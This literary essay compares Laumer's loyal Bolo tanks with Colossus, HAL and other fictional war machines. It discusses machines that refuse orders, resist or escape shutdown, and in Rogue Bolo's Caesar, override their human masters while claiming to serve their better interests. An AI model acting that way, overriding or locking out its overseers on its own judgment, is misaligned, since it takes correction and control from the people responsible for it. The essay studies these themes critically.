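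The Bolos, Colossus and HAL are uncomfortably alike in that none of them stops just because the people nearby want it to. The buried Bolo would have destroyed a city as surely as Colossus destroys Los Angeles. Readers forgive the Bolo partly because Laumer shows them what it thinks it is doing. Clarke's chapter inside HAL's mind likewise makes the killer pitiable, whereas Jones and Sargent keep their audience with Forbin, who learns only what Colossus chooses to tell him about itself.

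The word "loyal" still describes the Bolo accurately from any viewpoint, because in both stories it accepts the authority of a commander it recognises, even after long neglect. HAL recognises Bowman but refuses his direct order, and Colossus has stopped taking orders from anyone.

"Hostile" describes Colossus and HAL less well than "loyal" describes the Bolos. Neither sets out to harm people for its own sake, and each believes it is carrying out its task. The word also obscures a large difference in whether people can get in to shut them down. HAL's designers left a room where a man with a hand tool could disconnect its mind, and Bowman survives because he can reach it. Colossus has no such access because Forbin himself sealed the way in.

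## Why Laumer imagined war machines that could be trusted

Laumer was one of several writers of his time who imagined machines friendlier than Colossus and HAL. Isaac Asimov had been publishing stories about friendly robots since 1940. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a computer called Mike runs most of the machinery in a lunar colony, makes friends with its repairman and helps the colonists win their independence. Laumer probably knew about Mike, since the March 1966 issue of *Worlds of Science Fiction* (usually known as *If*) included both an instalment of Heinlein's novel and a story by Laumer.

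Hostile machines were popular too. Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are automatic warships that an extinct race built to win a war. Their orders are to destroy all life, and they killed their builders too. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge into a single mind. It kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

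Four famous examples can't show what most writers of the decade believed, but they do show that a friendly machine was nothing new. The Bolos are more unusual as friendly weapons. The Berserkers, Ellison's computer and Colossus were all built for war, and all of them turn on their makers. Asimov's robots mostly do civilian work. Mike does fight, but against its owners. It helps to overthrow the authority that runs the Moon, and it bombards Earth with rocks.

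Laumer also couldn't make his machines safe the way Asimov did because, as Brown points out, laws against harming humans would be wildly inappropriate for a weapon. Laumer needed some other reason for a Bolo not to fire on its own side.

If Laumer ever explained why he imagined war machines that could be trusted, the critics who write about the Bolos don't quote him. Paul Walker interviewed him for the magazine *Luna Monthly* in February 1973, and Author Wars' *Keith Laumer* lists a 1978 reprint in a book of Walker's interviews. The remark Bartholomew quotes from the interview in *Keith Laumer* is about diplomats: "I had no shortage of iniquitous memories of the Foreign Service." Laumer also wrote notes for the stories in *The Best of Keith Laumer* (1976), which include "A Relic of War". Weber, who has written Bolo stories too, thinks the Bolos are better than the people who built them, but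 says this "may or may not have been a deliberate statement" by Laumer. Any explanation of their loyalty therefore depends on interpreting the stories, with some help from Laumer's life.

### The good soldier

Laumer may have taken his idea of a good soldier and put it inside a tank. "Combat Unit" has a good deal of evidence for this. The narrator, a tank, remembers its brigade standing on a scarred plain while their battle anthem, "Ritual Fire Dance", plays from their "morale centers" and reminds them of the loneliness of victory. The commander holds a medal against the narrator's turret, the narrator welds it on, and the other tanks then share the narrator's memory of the battle in which it won the medal. A regiment does these things to make its members feel that they belong to it, though none of them would help a tank hit a target.

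The tank is also vain about its appearance. It has just been fighting off a mechanical claw without much concern, but it is "stunned into immobility" when it extends a scanner and sees that its hull, which it remembers as gleaming metal, is covered in corrosion and crumbling black paint.

Laumer had served in the army and the air force, so his choice of a tank needs explaining. William Keith, who wrote three Bolo novels in the late 1990s, discusses the choice in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview About Keith Laumer* (2024). He says that sea and air forces now fight at great distances, whereas ground troops may meet the enemy face to face and can deal directly with their commanders. His example is "The Last Command", in which an old officer climbs onto the radioactive hull of his former tank to talk to it. Keith notes that nobody could do that with a guided missile cruiser or a B-52, and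 the same is true of Colossus.

Military service doesn't reliably lead a writer to imagine loyal machines. Fred Saberhagen served in the US Air Force and invented the Berserkers, machines that set out to destroy all life. D. F. Jones, who wrote *Colossus*, was reportedly a naval officer, though the evidence for that is thinner. If he was, he came away with a very different idea from Laumer's of what a military machine might do.

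Laumer's own *A Plague of Demons* is another difficulty for the soldier model. Its rebels are real fighting men, so a soldier's character doesn't guarantee loyalty to whoever is in charge. The model does explain why a Bolo's loyalty is narrow, as many human soldiers' has been, and doesn't extend to whoever lived under the dome in "Combat Unit".

### Generals and officials

Laumer may also have trusted machines because he had a low opinion of the people in charge. Weber says Laumer had little inherent respect for the highest ranks of the military and liked giving characters of that rank ridiculous names. In story after story, a subordinate sees what has to be done and does it despite his superiors. Bartholomew lists the very competent man surrounded by idiots among Laumer's favourite themes. According to Hachette's *Rogue Bolo*, Laumer didn't become a full-time writer until 1965, so he was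 still taking orders himself when he published the early Bolo stories.

"The Last Command" fits this explanation well. In *Three 1960s Bolo stories by Keith Laumer*, the blogger mporcius (2019) explains that the trouble starts when the engineer Pete Reynolds blasts on top of an old weapons dump, which nobody told him about because the local government hadn't checked its records. When he tries to clear the area, the mayor and a journalist get in his way. mporcius finds Laumer's sympathy for soldiers and engineers and his contempt for politicians obvious, but not wrong.

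Weber sees a pattern across the series in which humans betray the Bolos through cowardice, greed, ignorance or panic, and the Bolos know it and defend them anyway. Keith found the machines "more human than any of the actually human characters". If Laumer thought this poorly of people, he might well have preferred to rely on a machine.

But the Americans in Jones's novel build Colossus because they, too, distrust human judgment. Since that distrust can lead to either a Bolo or Colossus, it can't explain the difference between them without some further assumption.

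Laumer's distrust was narrower than that, at least in the 1960s. He portrayed mayors and generals as fools, but the engineer Reynolds is sensible, and the retired lieutenant is the bravest person in his story. Laumer wanted a competent person in command, preferably someone on the spot who knew the machine, whereas Colossus's builders locked everybody out.

### "A Relic of War" and the neglected veteran

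Weber thinks the betrayals were partly Laumer's comment on how American society treated members of the armed forces in the 1960s and 1970s. "A Relic of War", from October 1969, is the best evidence for this view.

The story takes place in a small settlement on a distant planet. A hundred years earlier, human and alien armies fought a ferocious battle there, and the surrounding jungle is still full of wrecked tanks, guns and aircraft. In the town square stands a Bolo twenty-five feet wide, which hasn't moved since the war. Its official name is Unit 954, but the townspeople call it Bobby. They like to stop and chat, and it tells them about its battles. Brown says it has only a little of its old intelligence left. The Bolo reminds him of the old tanks and artillery pieces that stand outside American town halls and veterans' clubs.

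Then a government man called Crewe arrives to disable the Bolo. The townspeople see no danger in the friendly old machine and claim it as salvage, which they say puts it outside his authority. When Crewe switches on the transmitter that should shut Bobby down, the signal reaches an alien war machine that has lain dormant in the jungle since its side lost the battle. The alien machine attacks, and Bobby goes into action for the first time in a century, beats it and saves the town.

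The townspeople hold a small celebration and give Bobby a medal. Crewe makes sure no more enemy machines are active nearby, then comes back and shuts Bobby down. Bobby accepts this, as *Bolos* puts it, "bravely as a soldier should".

Weber is especially fond of this ending. He says that people who have to destroy a self-aware Bolo often think of it as murder, but that the Bolos, which never forget they are machines, see it differently. He also calls the final decision a betrayal, though he doesn't say who makes it. It probably isn't Crewe's alone, because he came to destroy Bobby and never pretended otherwise. The word fits the townspeople better, since they protected Bobby until they saw what it could do. Brown's comment that everyone's viewpoint has changed by the end also points to them.

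Crewe is an official who came to remove a real danger, though it is easy to be angry with him. File 770 (2010) observes that the story "hooks readers into caring about a vast, dangerous weapon system", and the alien machine is an example of why a government might worry about old weapons. After lying quiet for a hundred years, it wakes up and attacks a town full of people who have no quarrel with it. It may be as loyal to its side as Bobby is to the humans. Crewe caused this danger himself, though, because his own signal woke the machine.

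Other readers have seen the Bolos as standing for veterans. *Bolos* compares the army's refusal to pay for repairs in "The Last Command" with public indifference to veterans. mporcius wonders whether Laumer thought that he or other former soldiers hadn't received enough recognition. Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022) notes that the editors of the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down* took the story to be about veterans and duty, but that its reviewer had read it quite differently.

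The dates are a bigger problem for Weber. The loyal tank appeared in 1960, when the United States had a general for president and five years before American combat troops landed in Vietnam, so attitudes that developed later in the decade can't have inspired it. The Vietnam War was already dividing Americans by 1966, the date given for "The Last Command" on the copyright page of *The Compleat Bolo*.

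The tanks in "Combat Unit" rust in enemy hands, and their own side takes them back as soon as it hears from them, so the story doesn't have an ungrateful public either. Humans betray the machines only later in the series, after Laumer had already made his machine loyal.

*Bolos* suggests a different source for the old tanks that fits 1960 better. Laumer had been a young man during the Second World War, and nuclear missiles had since made tanks seem minor. That could explain why he kept writing about machines whose great days were over. It doesn't explain why they are loyal, because an abandoned machine could just as well be bitter. The idea of the neglected veteran probably shaped how Laumer used the Bolos' loyalty rather than inspiring it.

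He was still using it in "Final Mission", which appeared in the same 1986 volume as *Rogue Bolo*. Two boys accidentally wake a Bolo in a run-down war museum as aliens invade. The town drunk turns out to be a forgotten general who lost his position for refusing to burn out the reactors of the Bolo regiments after a war. The Bolo, Johnny, saves everyone. This time the humans honour it and let it live, and it spends its retirement translating *Gilgamesh*.

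### One tank or a whole arsenal

Laumer also gave himself an easier problem than Jones did. A Bolo is one tank among many, it has an enemy to fight, and it normally has a commander. Colossus controls a whole country's missiles and can threaten everybody at once.

In "The Last Command", the buried Bolo is forty-five feet high, and the planet's defence force can't get through its armour. But it is out of ammunition and crawls at about two miles an hour, so the humans have time to find its old friend, a ninety-year-old man, and get him to it. When Colossus launches a missile at a city, there is no time to try anything similar.

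The Berserkers are a strong objection to relying on this explanation alone. An outside enemy keeps a weapon's owners safe only if the weapon can tell the two apart. Like the Bolos, the Berserkers were made to fight an outside enemy, but that didn't protect their builders, who had defined the target as life in general and kept no way of calling the machines off.

A commander helps, but he can't fully explain a Bolo's loyalty, since the tank in "Combat Unit" stays loyal without one. The Bolos' circumstances limit the damage one of them can do by mistake and make that Bolo easier to correct, but they don't explain why it wants to serve.

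### *Rogue Bolo*

In *Rogue Bolo* (1986), Laumer took most of those limits away. An empire that rules a future Earth builds an enormous new Bolo, Unit CSR, which people call Caesar and Brown describes as nearly omnipotent. Laumer tells the story through letters, notes, transcripts and messages, largely as a farce about the humans. Caesar soon realises that its masters can't be trusted and starts making the decisions itself. It is the human race's only defence against an alien invasion, and it protects people even though it no longer obeys them.

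Laumer gave this machine the name of Julius Caesar, a successful general who turned his army on his own government and ended up ruling Rome. The publisher emphasizes the threat when describing *The Compleat Bolo*, writing that the Bolo now controls the galaxy, that it may be mankind's worst enemy or only hope, and that its war plan may be one that "doesn't take humanity into account". Brown is more reassuring about the novel. He writes that Caesar, though insubordinate, remains "unwaveringly loyal to the better interests of its human creators".

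Colossus also claims to be serving people's better interests when it stops taking their orders. By 1977 Jones's sequels had given Colossus an alien threat to defend Earth against, so its job is much the same as Caesar's. An important difference is that Colossus kills people to make the rest obey. But people living under either one have the same basic problem, because a machine they can't overrule decides what is good for them.

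Readers can trust Caesar mainly because Laumer has made the humans idiots and the machine right. SF Encyclopedia describes the typical Laumer superman as a loner who discovers that he is far superior to ordinary people and often takes over their world from behind the scenes. The description is of his human heroes, but it fits Caesar very well. Caesar also resembles Laumer's earlier hero Retief, who is always proved right. In this novel, Laumer's low opinion of people in authority has become stronger than his earlier wish to see a good officer in command.

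Brown reads the whole series as a warning about armed machines, although he thinks it also makes clear that humans use the power of life and death badly. He begins his essay with the old question of who guards the guards. In the best possible world, he says, loyalty and honour are themselves a check on military power, but machines bring new problems. In Caesar's case, the machine's own loyalty is the only check left.

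Writing in 2016, Brown applied the warning to real weapons. People still decided whether a drone fired, but he expected that to become harder as opponents fought for control of the radio signals between operator and machine. Armies would then be tempted to let the machines fight on their own. He thought these would probably be swarms of small machines rather than giants like the Bolos, and he wasn't looking forward to them, because he doubted anyone would ever build one "as loyal and wise as a Bolo".
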